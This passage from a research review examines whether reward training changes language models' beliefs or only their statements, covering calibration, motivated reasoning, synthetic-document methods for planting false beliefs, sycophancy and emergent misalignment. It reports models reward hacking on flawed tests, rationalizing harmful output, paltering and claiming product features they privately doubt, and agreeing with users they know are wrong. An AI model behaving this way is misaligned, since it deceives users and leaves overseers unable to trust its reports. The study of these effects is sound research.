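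Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, counter this pessimism with deliberate optimism. They build on a method that Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982, in which an agent chooses the model that maximizes

α × (the best return possible according to the model) + (the average log-probability of the observed data).

The number α controls the strength of the optimism. Kumar and Becker showed that if α shrinks toward zero, but more slowly than 1/t after t observations, the agent's estimates and choices converge to the true model and the best policy. In that case, the optimism is temporary and helps the agent find the truth.

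To use this in neural networks, Mete and colleagues took the standard update that makes rewarding actions more likely and applied it to the model's predicted events, with a small α of 0.0001. This trains the model to imagine rewarding events more often. They added the update to DreamerV3, an agent that learns from imagined experience, and tested it on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the average score rose from 97% to 153%.

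About 97% of that gain came from two games, Krull and Up N Down. In Krull the median score fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional runs must have raised the mean. Across all 26 games, the optimistic agent had a higher mean score in 14, a lower one in 11 and the same in one. The stronger evidence comes from tasks with rare rewards, where exploration matters most. In Private Eye, for example, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as the original after 40 million samples.

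Too much optimism hurt performance. When the researchers raised α to 0.1, the agent did poorly on a task where it had to swing up and balance a pole. They also kept α constant in their main experiments, so Kumar and Becker's proof doesn't guarantee that the bias will disappear. Babaeizadeh and colleagues had already found a similar tension between accuracy and exploration. When all their models learned from the same data, the ones that fit the data better usually performed better, but they often weren't the best when each agent had to collect its own data.

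### Whether task reward makes language models overconfident

The two calculations of optimism apply to agents whose training objective depends on their own predictions. A coding agent trained on task reward succeeds or fails on real tests, so an inflated estimate doesn't by itself raise its reward. The 53% and 7.7 examples therefore don't show that task reward makes language models optimistic. But the same weights hold a language model's knowledge and determine its actions, so training on reward could distort its estimates in other ways.

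Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, made models' confidence less well calibrated. They then had models state a confidence with each answer and subtracted that confidence's Brier score from the reward, which improved calibration. Suppose an agent's patch has a 27% chance of working. The agent's average reward is about −0.13 if it states 72% confidence and about 0.07 if it states 27%. If an agent reports its true chance p of being right, its average reward is p², so it still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

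Overconfidence can also come from a technical detail of training unrelated to the system's goals. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained language models to predict chance events, including the results of biological experiments. Models trained with GRPO, a popular method that compares several responses to the same prompt, became overconfident. Two other methods, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models.

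The overconfidence comes from a step in which GRPO divides the differences between responses by the spread of their scores. Without the division, and with a good scoring rule, a miss lowers a confident estimate by more than a hit raises it, so for an event that happens 70% of the time the two effects balance at 70%. The division makes hits and misses count about equally, and since hits are more common, the estimate keeps rising toward certainty. An estimate for an event with a 30% chance would fall toward zero. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, the overconfidence disappeared. Like MuZero's loss, GRPO exaggerates whatever is likely, whether or not it is desirable.

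Task reward also teaches agents little about their own chances of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) had agents state their confidence as they worked, then measured how often they were more confident in a successful attempt than in a failed one. Untrained agents scored 50%, the same as guessing, and agents trained on task reward alone scored only 56%. With each of six rewards for accurate confidence, agents scored between 82% and 88%.

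This measure wouldn't detect an agent that overstated every estimate by the same amount, so it can't rule out general optimism. But the small effect of task reward fits the view that training corrects only the beliefs it tests. The untrained agents' uncertainty about each next word also predicted their success better than their stated confidence did, so they had information they didn't report.

### Motivated reasoning after reinforcement learning

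Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for starting from a desired conclusion and emphasizing whatever supports it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether reinforcement learning produces reasoning like this in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model. They trained the model in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of the others, they rewarded it for always recommending one of four things: a risky option, a safe option, an immediate payoff or a delayed payoff.

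The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. For every training prompt, the researchers generated 16 responses, scored them, and trained the model toward the best and away from the worst. They repeated this for ten rounds, then gave the model new questions along with written principles that conflicted with its training. For instance, if they had trained the model to prefer immediate payoffs, they told it to favor delayed ones.

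As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify what they had learned to do. In one case, the model wrote that producing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rating rose over training in all five settings. The models made excuses for whichever behavior they were trained toward, whether caution or risk-taking.

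To check the automated ratings, one researcher rated 50 examples from one of the settings. The ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. This is good agreement, but disobedience itself may have partly influenced the automated rater, which was given both the principles and the reasoning. Genuine reasoning declined at about the same rate as obedience. For the payoff and risk questions, the main instructions also had the model state which answer seemed correct before considering the principles, which may have made it more likely to produce excuses. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less steadily.

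These results show that reward can change the arguments a model gives, but they don't show that it changes what the model believes. A model trained to recommend gambles might come to overestimate their odds, which would be wishful thinking. Or it might estimate the odds correctly but write the same text, using whatever argument leads to the answer that training reinforced.

Examining the model's activations could help distinguish these possibilities. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes a test using multiple-choice questions. The model answers each question twice, once normally and once with a possibly misleading hint that favors one option. Researchers then compare the answers and the activations. If the activations still favored the original answer while the written reasoning supported the hinted one, the model would be rationalizing without having changed its belief.

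*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found no general tendency for reward to make agents stick to a favored action. It used much simpler models, small language models trained from scratch on puzzle games. The games came from a player that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the right response to each failure was known exactly. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched to a different action after a failure about as often as that player did. Afterward, they switched more often where switching helped and less often where it didn't. But when the original games contained very little switching, reinforcement learning made it even rarer, including where it was the right choice, because the models had too few successful switches to learn from.

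Researchers could test for wishful thinking more directly by training two copies of a model on the same gambles, rewarding one whenever it takes a gamble and the other according to the result. They would then ask both copies to estimate the odds of new gambles and to bet on whether other people's gambles will succeed, with no reward for favoring either side. If the first copy is more optimistic than the second in both its estimates and its bets, the reward changed its beliefs. If its odds stay accurate but it keeps recommending gambles, the reward changed only its choices.

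## Whether false beliefs planted in language models last

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a false belief planted in an AI will grow fragile as the AI gets better at thinking, because the belief will conflict with so much else the AI knows. Researchers can test part of this prediction by planting falsehoods in language models and then trying to dislodge them. Developers might also plant falsehoods for practical reasons, such as to make a model believe it is in real use during a test, or to replace its knowledge of weapons with plausible errors.

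### Three ways to plant a belief

Suppose a researcher wants a model to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The simplest method is to put the claim in the system prompt, the instructions a model is given before a conversation. This leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A second method edits the weights directly. AlphaEdit, a leading example, treats part of the network as a store of keys and values. It finds the activations that represent the subject ("the optimal temperature for cake baking") and changes the weights so that those activations retrieve "450°F". It handles one short statement at a time.

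The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on a large number of generated documents written as if the false claim were true. Anthropic researchers introduced it in April 2025 and reported that it planted all but the most implausible claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined the method and compared it with the other two. They used a language model to write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. The model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised 40,000 documents, totaling about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text. The web pages helped keep the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.

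Models trained on paraphrases of a single description repeated the claim as readily as models trained on varied documents when asked about it, but they were much worse at applying it elsewhere.

### How deep the planted beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which a planted claim behaves like knowledge from a model's original training. It has three parts:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly. For the cake claim, they asked for smart-oven software and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out.
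- Robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny. They told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
- Internal representation is whether probes classify the claim as true.

They planted 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were about earlier events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last group contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

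Prompted models used the claims in their work but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit performed badly on nearly every test, and often instilled one consequence of a claim without the others. Training on synthetic documents did well on both generality and robustness for most claims. In the debates, some of the trained models cited details from the invented world to try to persuade their opponent.

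Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In the functional sense, this is at best part of a belief, since it guides the model in only some settings. The researchers could also predict which claims would take hold. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

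The probe results were more mixed. Ordinary truth probes usually classified the planted claims as true, but they did the same for prompted models, which abandon their claims under pressure. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in it and trained probes to tell false from true, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes missed all the false events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before, but they identified most of the other false claims. The model may still have represented those claims as false. But the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected a trace of that.

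Other researchers have had more trouble getting planted beliefs to generalize. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that models often recalled a planted claim when asked about it but ignored it while working on a task. Recall improved when the documents resembled the task. For instance, a document about how regulators view a certain programming style might have no effect on a coding job unless it discussed that kind of job.

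### Longer reasoning and larger models

If general reasoning exposes isolated errors, a model that reasons for longer should be more likely to find them. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They planted six claims and told the model to look for contradictions with other information it had learned. They varied the length of its reasoning from almost nothing to about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that it only repeated itself. The extra reasoning made almost no difference. One response included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still concluded that 450°F was correct.

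The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved toward the truth on claims that contradicted basic knowledge and away from the truth on plausible ones. One would expect this if models check claims against their other beliefs as they reason, since those beliefs can expose only the errors they bear on.

Models also seem not to question planted claims unprompted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers left out the web pages and another safeguard, which should have made the claims slightly easier to recognize as planted, but they searched all their models' responses and found no clear case of doubt. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may give models no practice at questioning what they firmly believe. Future training might give them that practice if developers want better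 judgment, but questioning firm beliefs may be of little use in most tasks.

False beliefs planted in larger models were at least as firm as those planted in smaller ones, across three families of models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In the GPT-4.1 family, the most capable that Slocum and colleagues tested, the method worked best on the largest model. They think larger models may learn more from the same documents.

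Planted falsehoods can also damage a model's other knowledge. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* compared two small models. The 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs to fit the falsehood but also changed unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept unrelated beliefs intact but didn't always adjust related ones, so it could hold a falsehood along with truths that conflict with it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about a single falsehood became worse at telling real things from fictional ones. The connections among beliefs that the flat-earth argument relies on to correct an error can also spread it.

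### Belief or performance

A model that had only learned to act as if it believed the planted claim might pass all of these tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that researchers check a planted belief with the same methods as any other belief, so planting it doesn't make it easier to verify.

Slocum and colleagues addressed this by telling a model to pretend that a claim was true. The model kept up the pretense well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning, whereas models trained on synthetic documents to believe the claim kept affirming it. That difference may not be reliable. Another experimenter told the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, to pretend that honey spoils quickly, and it did so almost every time, even when told that its recent training had included something false.

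Changes to the training documents provide better evidence. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Models could easily recognize the warning when asked, yet it weakened the training's effect only for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. When the researchers instead trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, it gave the true answers again once they removed the instruction. Learning to pretend therefore left no false belief, whereas learning from the documents had an effect that lasted outside any stated role. That effect could still be a role that the model now plays by default.

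One experiment tried to distinguish belief from role-play by using a claim that a model should refuse to act out. The experimenter who had tried the honey claim trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents describing bleach as an effective sports drink, then posed as a user about to drink some. A model that was only playing along should warn the user, while a real believer should approve. The trained model rarely approved. The highest approval rate, 20%, came from a model that had only been told to pretend, so a harmful claim doesn't reliably stop role-play. The trained model also did poorly on ordinary questions testing for the belief, which suggests that the training failed to plant it, so the low approval rate doesn't show that planted beliefs are fake. A better test might plant a claim that is harmless by itself, such as that uranium is lighter than air, and then ask whether it is safe to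 jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

Training can also improve a model's results on belief tests without changing what it believes. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief only if it used the claim and didn't mention the prompt as its source. After training on 10,000 claims, the share of such responses to simple questions about claims the model had never seen rose from 9% to 86%. They then rewarded such responses directly with reinforcement learning, which raised the share further on several tests, but they warn that the model may just have learned not to mention the prompt.

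For that reason, they also translated activations from the middle of the network into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. A false claim in the tag produced many such words in the original model, but no more than a true claim did in the trained model, which is some evidence against hidden disbelief. However, the trained model gave up its claims more readily when users pushed back than models trained on documents about a single claim did.

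### What later training does

Planted beliefs might last through a conversation but fade with further training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) measured how well edits to a model's weights survive such training. After Llama 2 received 1,000 AlphaEdit changes, further training on commonsense questions lowered the edits' success rate from 93% to 50%. With a different editing method on GPT-2 XL, further training raised the rate by 3 percentage points. The new training was unrelated to the edited facts, so the losses look more like accidental overwriting than the correction of errors.

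In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) examined whether a planted belief shapes what a model learns next. They chose a belief about reward hacking, in which a model passes tests by exploiting their flaws. Models that learn to reward hack often start to misbehave in other ways, such as by framing a colleague for misconduct. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then defended this view in tests adapted from tests of belief depth, including in debates.

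Next, they taught the model to cheat by using reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. When they told an ordinary model during this training that cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehavior didn't appear. The planted belief seemed to make the misbehavior worse, although it should have prevented it too. On a combined misalignment score, the models with the planted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without it.

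Planting worked better when there was no existing association to overcome. After reading documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat began to reason about ethics that way. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add an association more easily than remove one. The old association apparently persisted alongside the new opinion and continued to influence learning. This suggests that belief-depth tests can overstate how much planting has changed, though the experiment used one model and a belief that is partly about values.

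OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether planted material survives while a model becomes more capable. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. Both copies then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Afterward, they still differed somewhat on questions that resembled the documents, but not consistently in conversations or longer tasks. However, the documents described fictional scenarios and the tests measured behavior, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a false belief about the world.

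### The flat-earth prediction

These results support one part of the flat-earth argument, since the falsehoods that conflicted with the most other knowledge were the hardest to plant and the easiest to remove. But the results also show that current models can keep many subtler falsehoods, even when the models look for contradictions.

But Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that an immature AI could hold such beliefs, and their prediction is about much better thinkers. The comparison of model sizes doesn't test that prediction. Every model learned the falsehood shortly before the tests, so a larger model's greater ability to learn from the documents could have hidden a greater ability to recognize that they were false. The models also couldn't gather evidence, for example by baking a cake, and they reasoned for far less time than an agent that works on one problem for hours. Sutradhar and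 Roger, whose largest model had 27 billion parameters, think beliefs could become harder to plant as models gain firmer knowledge and more insight into their own states.

A decisive experiment would plant falsehoods in a model, make that model more capable through training that never mentions their subjects, and measure its beliefs throughout. The planted falsehoods would be well connected, meaning that they conflict with much else the model has learned. Since any further training can erase what a model has learned, the experiment would also need to plant two kinds of claims for comparison: true ones, and isolated falsehoods that conflict with almost nothing. Suppose the model starts out accepting 90% of each kind. If it ends up accepting 30% of the well-connected falsehoods but 80% of the other claims, its growing ability has probably exposed the errors. If acceptance of all three kinds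 falls to 50%, the new training has merely overwritten them. If the model becomes far better at reasoning but still accepts 90% of the well-connected falsehoods, that would count strongly against the prediction.

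## Whether feedback training changes a model's beliefs or only its statements

Researchers train models on synthetic documents to change what the models believe, whereas developers who train a model on feedback are usually trying to change what it does, and any change in its beliefs is a side effect. In an earlier example, the people who rate a coding agent's advice all wrongly think that rewriting a program in a newer language makes it more secure. Training on their ratings will lead the agent to recommend rewrites. The agent may come to believe that rewrites improve security, or it may recommend them while continuing to represent that claim as false.

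If training changes the belief, a probe of the agent's activations should start to classify the claim as true, and the agent should choose the claim on forced-choice questions and rely on it in work that nobody rates. If training changes only statements, the agent's free text should change most, because that is what the raters scored, and the probe's results should stay about the same. Forced-choice answers are harder to predict in that case. They are statements too, but a bare "A" or "B" is so unlike the advice the raters scored that training may not change them.

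### Truth directions before and after training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that developers had then trained as assistants. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and used simple statements, such as that Seattle is in France. For each model, they computed a truth direction:

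t = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements).

The truth directions were very similar before and after assistant training. A probe built on the base Llama model classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly from the assistant's activations, compared with 94.7% for a probe built on the assistant. The two probes' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other on all six subjects. Adding the base model's truth direction to the assistant's activations also changed its answers from "false" to "true" about as well as adding the assistant's own direction.

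The same method can detect changes that training does make. A similar direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. The Llama assistant refused 98% of these requests, but only 1% after Du and colleagues removed its own refusal direction. When they instead removed the direction found in the base model from the assistant, it still refused 95%, so assistant training had largely replaced that direction.

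A stable truth direction means the assistant still represents truth in much the same way, but individual claims can move along it. The claim about rewrites could move from the false end to the true end without changing the direction. The test statements would not reveal this, because they cover facts such as which country Seattle is in, and raters don't reward an assistant for getting those wrong.

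*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines models whose answers training did distort. After reinforcement learning, some gave the same verdict every time, yet a probe fitted beforehand could still read the truth from their activations. This is better evidence that training can change a model's statements without removing the underlying information.

### What a shopping assistant saw and what it claimed

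Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared the information a model had with its statements to customers. The model acted as an assistant helping a customer choose among three products. The customer could see only the prices, while the assistant had a table of features. The researchers varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave no information about it. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

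| What the assistant's table showed | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | Said the product had the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues measured how closely the assistant's claims followed the table using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269. They estimated the assistant's beliefs separately by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to each answer. These beliefs changed far less than the claims did. The assistant now said that products had features even when it gave this a low probability, so the researchers concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

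"Machine Bullshit" measures the gap between an assistant's beliefs and its claims with a "Bullshit Index", defined as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the assistant's probability that a claim is true and whether it makes the claim. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The paper interprets this as indifference to truth, but a lower threshold for making claims can also raise the index. Suppose an assistant's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it makes a claim whenever its probability is above 0.5, the index is about 0.13. With a threshold of 0.05, the index is about 0.62, although the assistant's beliefs still completely determine its claims. Both explanations fit the hypothesis that training changed statements more than beliefs.

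RLHF also produced more paltering, or misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became the most harmful of the four behaviors the researchers tracked, and its harm to customers' choices nearly doubled. A probe that checked each sentence for falsehood would miss paltering because each sentence is true.

However, the facts in this experiment were in the assistant's prompt, and training could hardly make it disbelieve a table it was reading. The claim about rewrites is more like the blank entries, because in both cases nothing the assistant can read contradicts an optimistic guess.

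### Training that moves what a model represents as true

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes standard fine-tuning as shaping a model's actions, not its beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues found that this is often, but not always, true. They made Llama 3.3 70B take on the views of 15 historical characters, then tested it on false claims that each character would have accepted. For Darwin, one such claim was that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They scaled their probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

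Prompting the model with a description of the character changed its statements but hardly changed what it represented as true. Fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character had only slightly more effect. Character training, a longer procedure, had a larger effect. It first trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character over answers that don't, then trains it on descriptions of itself in that role. The first step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training, so this result is directly relevant to what feedback can do.

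| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false claims toward "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad response. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and how reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Sturgeon and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training on bad medical advice. Afterward, only 6% of their Llama model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, but its representation of truth had shifted well beyond medicine. The biggest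 shifts, shown in the table, were for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible, while the representation of neutral statements barely changed. The model also defended false claims 56% of the time and ordinary truths 35% of the time.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on a character with the same method and number of examples changed less. Training on insecure code produced the same pattern. So training that scores only a model's outputs can change what it represents as true, even on subjects that aren't in the training data.

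Training may also change which persona a model adopts by default while leaving its knowledge intact. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" that was active in every misaligned model tested. Adding the feature strengthened the misbehavior, and removing it weakened it. A small amount of further training on harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, could reverse the misbehavior, so the models probably never lost the underlying knowledge. By the functional definition, though, a default that guides a model's answers and reasoning in most settings is at least close to a belief.

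Milder training has produced similar evidence. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to react like an ordinary person with a certain positive or negative belief talking to a counselor. The models still favored that belief in other settings, at 44% to 88% of the original strength. On unrelated tasks, models with a negative belief were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely than models with the matching positive belief to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. Their accuracy on factual questions changed much less.

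### Why grading rewards confident guesses

Most feedback doesn't aim to give a model a new character. It often makes the model guess, because all-or-nothing grading favors a guess over "I don't know". A model can start guessing in this way without changing its beliefs.

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions, and each has a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. If one answers "I don't know" to those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second about 70. Developers who rely on this test will prefer the second model, although both know the same things. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Human raters who prefer confident answers create the same incentive to guess, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, the reward models that imitate these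 raters learn the preference too.

Asking a model the same question several times may reveal that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. A model with a firm false belief would probably have repeated one date. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have answered without a settled belief, rather than sincerely reporting a false one.

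Under the penalty for wrong answers described earlier, such guesses would lower a model's score on average. If each error in the 100-question test lost 3 points, the model that always guesses would score about −20, while the one that responds "I don't know" instead of guessing would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question also include the confidence level above which answering raises the expected score, which is 75% in this case. They argue that a separate test of honesty would have little influence while the main rankings still rewarded guessing.

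### Calibration before and after feedback

The earlier point that next-token prediction rewards accurate probabilities also applies to whole responses. Kalai and colleagues consider the set of responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability. Let δ be the gap between the total probability the model gives this set and how often its members appear in the training text. If the model multiplied those probabilities by a factor s and rescaled everything to add up to 1, its loss L would change at the rate

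|dL/ds| = δ, at s = 1.

Unless δ is zero, a small adjustment in one direction would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the gap.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right after pretraining, but matched much less well after post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps locate the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, while a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO) was significantly miscalibrated.

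It is tempting to conclude that preference training makes models believe their answers too strongly, but feedback also changes what an output probability means. Suppose a model believes that A is right with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Next-token prediction rewards it for giving A a probability of 60%. With a reward for correct answers, a model that picks A with probability q is right with probability

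0.6q + 0.4(1 − q),

which is highest when q is 1. A fully trained model would always answer A. Its output probabilities would look badly overconfident even if some internal state still put A at 60%.

Damani and colleagues provide evidence that such information can survive. They trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on questions that require combining several facts. When they then compared a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 50% of the time, the same as chance. But the probabilities of the words in the answers ranked such pairs correctly 72% of the time, so the model had information about its reliability that it didn't report. A simple probe of the model's last layer reached only 55%, and would have missed most of this information if used alone.

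Rewarding calibration made the model's stated confidence much more useful. When Damani and colleagues added the Brier penalty described earlier, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 with ordinary training to 0.03. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it. On mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over to six other sets of questions, where the gap was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the penalty. On those questions, the stated confidence of the model trained with the penalty ranked right answers above wrong ones 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the word probabilities of the model given ordinary training. The penalty may therefore have given the model new information about its reliability, as well as training it to report information it already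 had.

Developers have to choose the penalty carefully. With the Brier penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.25 on average, and an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. With a logarithmic penalty, the uncertain answer earns 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while the wrong answer still earns 0, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

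### What happens inside a sycophantic answer

Sycophancy is agreeing with users to please them, even when they are wrong. A sycophantic model might fail to detect the user's error, or it might detect the error and agree anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looked for signs of the error inside twelve models. It examined attention heads, the components that move information between words. It identified the heads that responded most strongly to whether a user's opinion was correct, and those that responded most strongly to whether a plain statement was correct, with no user involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both cases.

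When he silenced the shared heads in the small model Gemma 2 2B, the rate at which it agreed with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging plain statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to carry a warning signal that helps the model avoid agreeing with mistaken users. The accuracy check is less informative for Qwen3 8B, which scored 50% on true-or-false judgments both before and after. That is the score expected from guessing, so the check could not show whether silencing the heads reduced accuracy.

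Further training can reduce a model's sycophantic agreement without removing its internal signal that a statement is false. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B differ only in their post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 changed only from 57 to 51. Pandey also used DPO to train two smaller models against sycophancy. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, while a probe fitted on sycophantic answers remained about as good at detecting plain false statements.

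*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) objects that comparing right and wrong opinions probably identifies heads that track truth rather than heads that respond to the user's opinion. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the same heads produce the agreement. It does little to weaken the claim that the model registers the error, because that claim depends on there being heads that track truth.

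*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a more direct test of how a user's opinion affects a model's answer. The researchers ran the same question with and without the opinion, then copied activations from one run into the other at a late layer. Copying from the run without the opinion reduced sycophancy by 36% in a Llama model, and copying in the other direction made the model sycophantic. This suggests that much of the opinion's effect occurs after the model has done most of its processing of the question.

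Models that reason at length may differ, because a model that registers the user's error at first may reason its way to the user's view by the end. That would be a change of belief lasting for one conversation. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes to predict how strongly a model favored the right answer over the user's wrong one as it reasoned. In a reasoning version of Llama 8B, the probes did 15 percentage points better than predictions based on the text alone, so the model's internal state was shifting in ways its words didn't show. In Falcon-H1R, predictions based on the text did better by about 9 points.

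### Where the measures can mislead

A probe meant to detect truth can instead detect the answer a model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that researchers often fit a probe on tasks where they expect the model to answer truthfully, so the true answer and the expected answer are always the same. When the task then calls for the opposite of the truth, a probe that ranks statements correctly by truth 37% of the time ranks them correctly by expected answer 63% of the time. A researcher who saw only the 37% might conclude that training had reversed the model's beliefs. A different probe could still recover the truth in such cases, but this would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

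Training can also change how a model represents truth, so a probe fitted before training may misread the new activations, while one refitted afterward may find information that no longer affects the model's behavior. Sturgeon and colleagues used both probes where they could. The shift from emergent misalignment was at least as large with the old probe as with the new one, so refitting did not cause it. For character training, the new probe showed the model giving less credence to modern truths, but the old one didn't. The model's behavior supported the new probe's result, since it denied such truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

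*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that probes separated honest from dishonest conditions better after models had trained on wrong answers. It warns, however, that the probes may have detected traces of the training rather than a difference in honesty.

As the section on calibration describes, a reward can push forced-choice probabilities toward 0 or 1 without changing any belief. The belief estimates in the shopping experiment share this problem, but they are more convincing because they stayed fairly stable while the claims changed. A general distortion of the model's outputs would not easily explain that difference.

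### An experiment that would decide

The studies that found stable beliefs mostly used facts that the model already knew or could read in its prompt. The hypotheses' predictions differ more when the model has no firm view on a claim and the raters share an error about it. An experiment could therefore use two false claims about software, one that the model initially rejects with confidence and one about which it is unsure, such as the claim that rewrites improve security. Raters would reward advice that assumes either claim is true.

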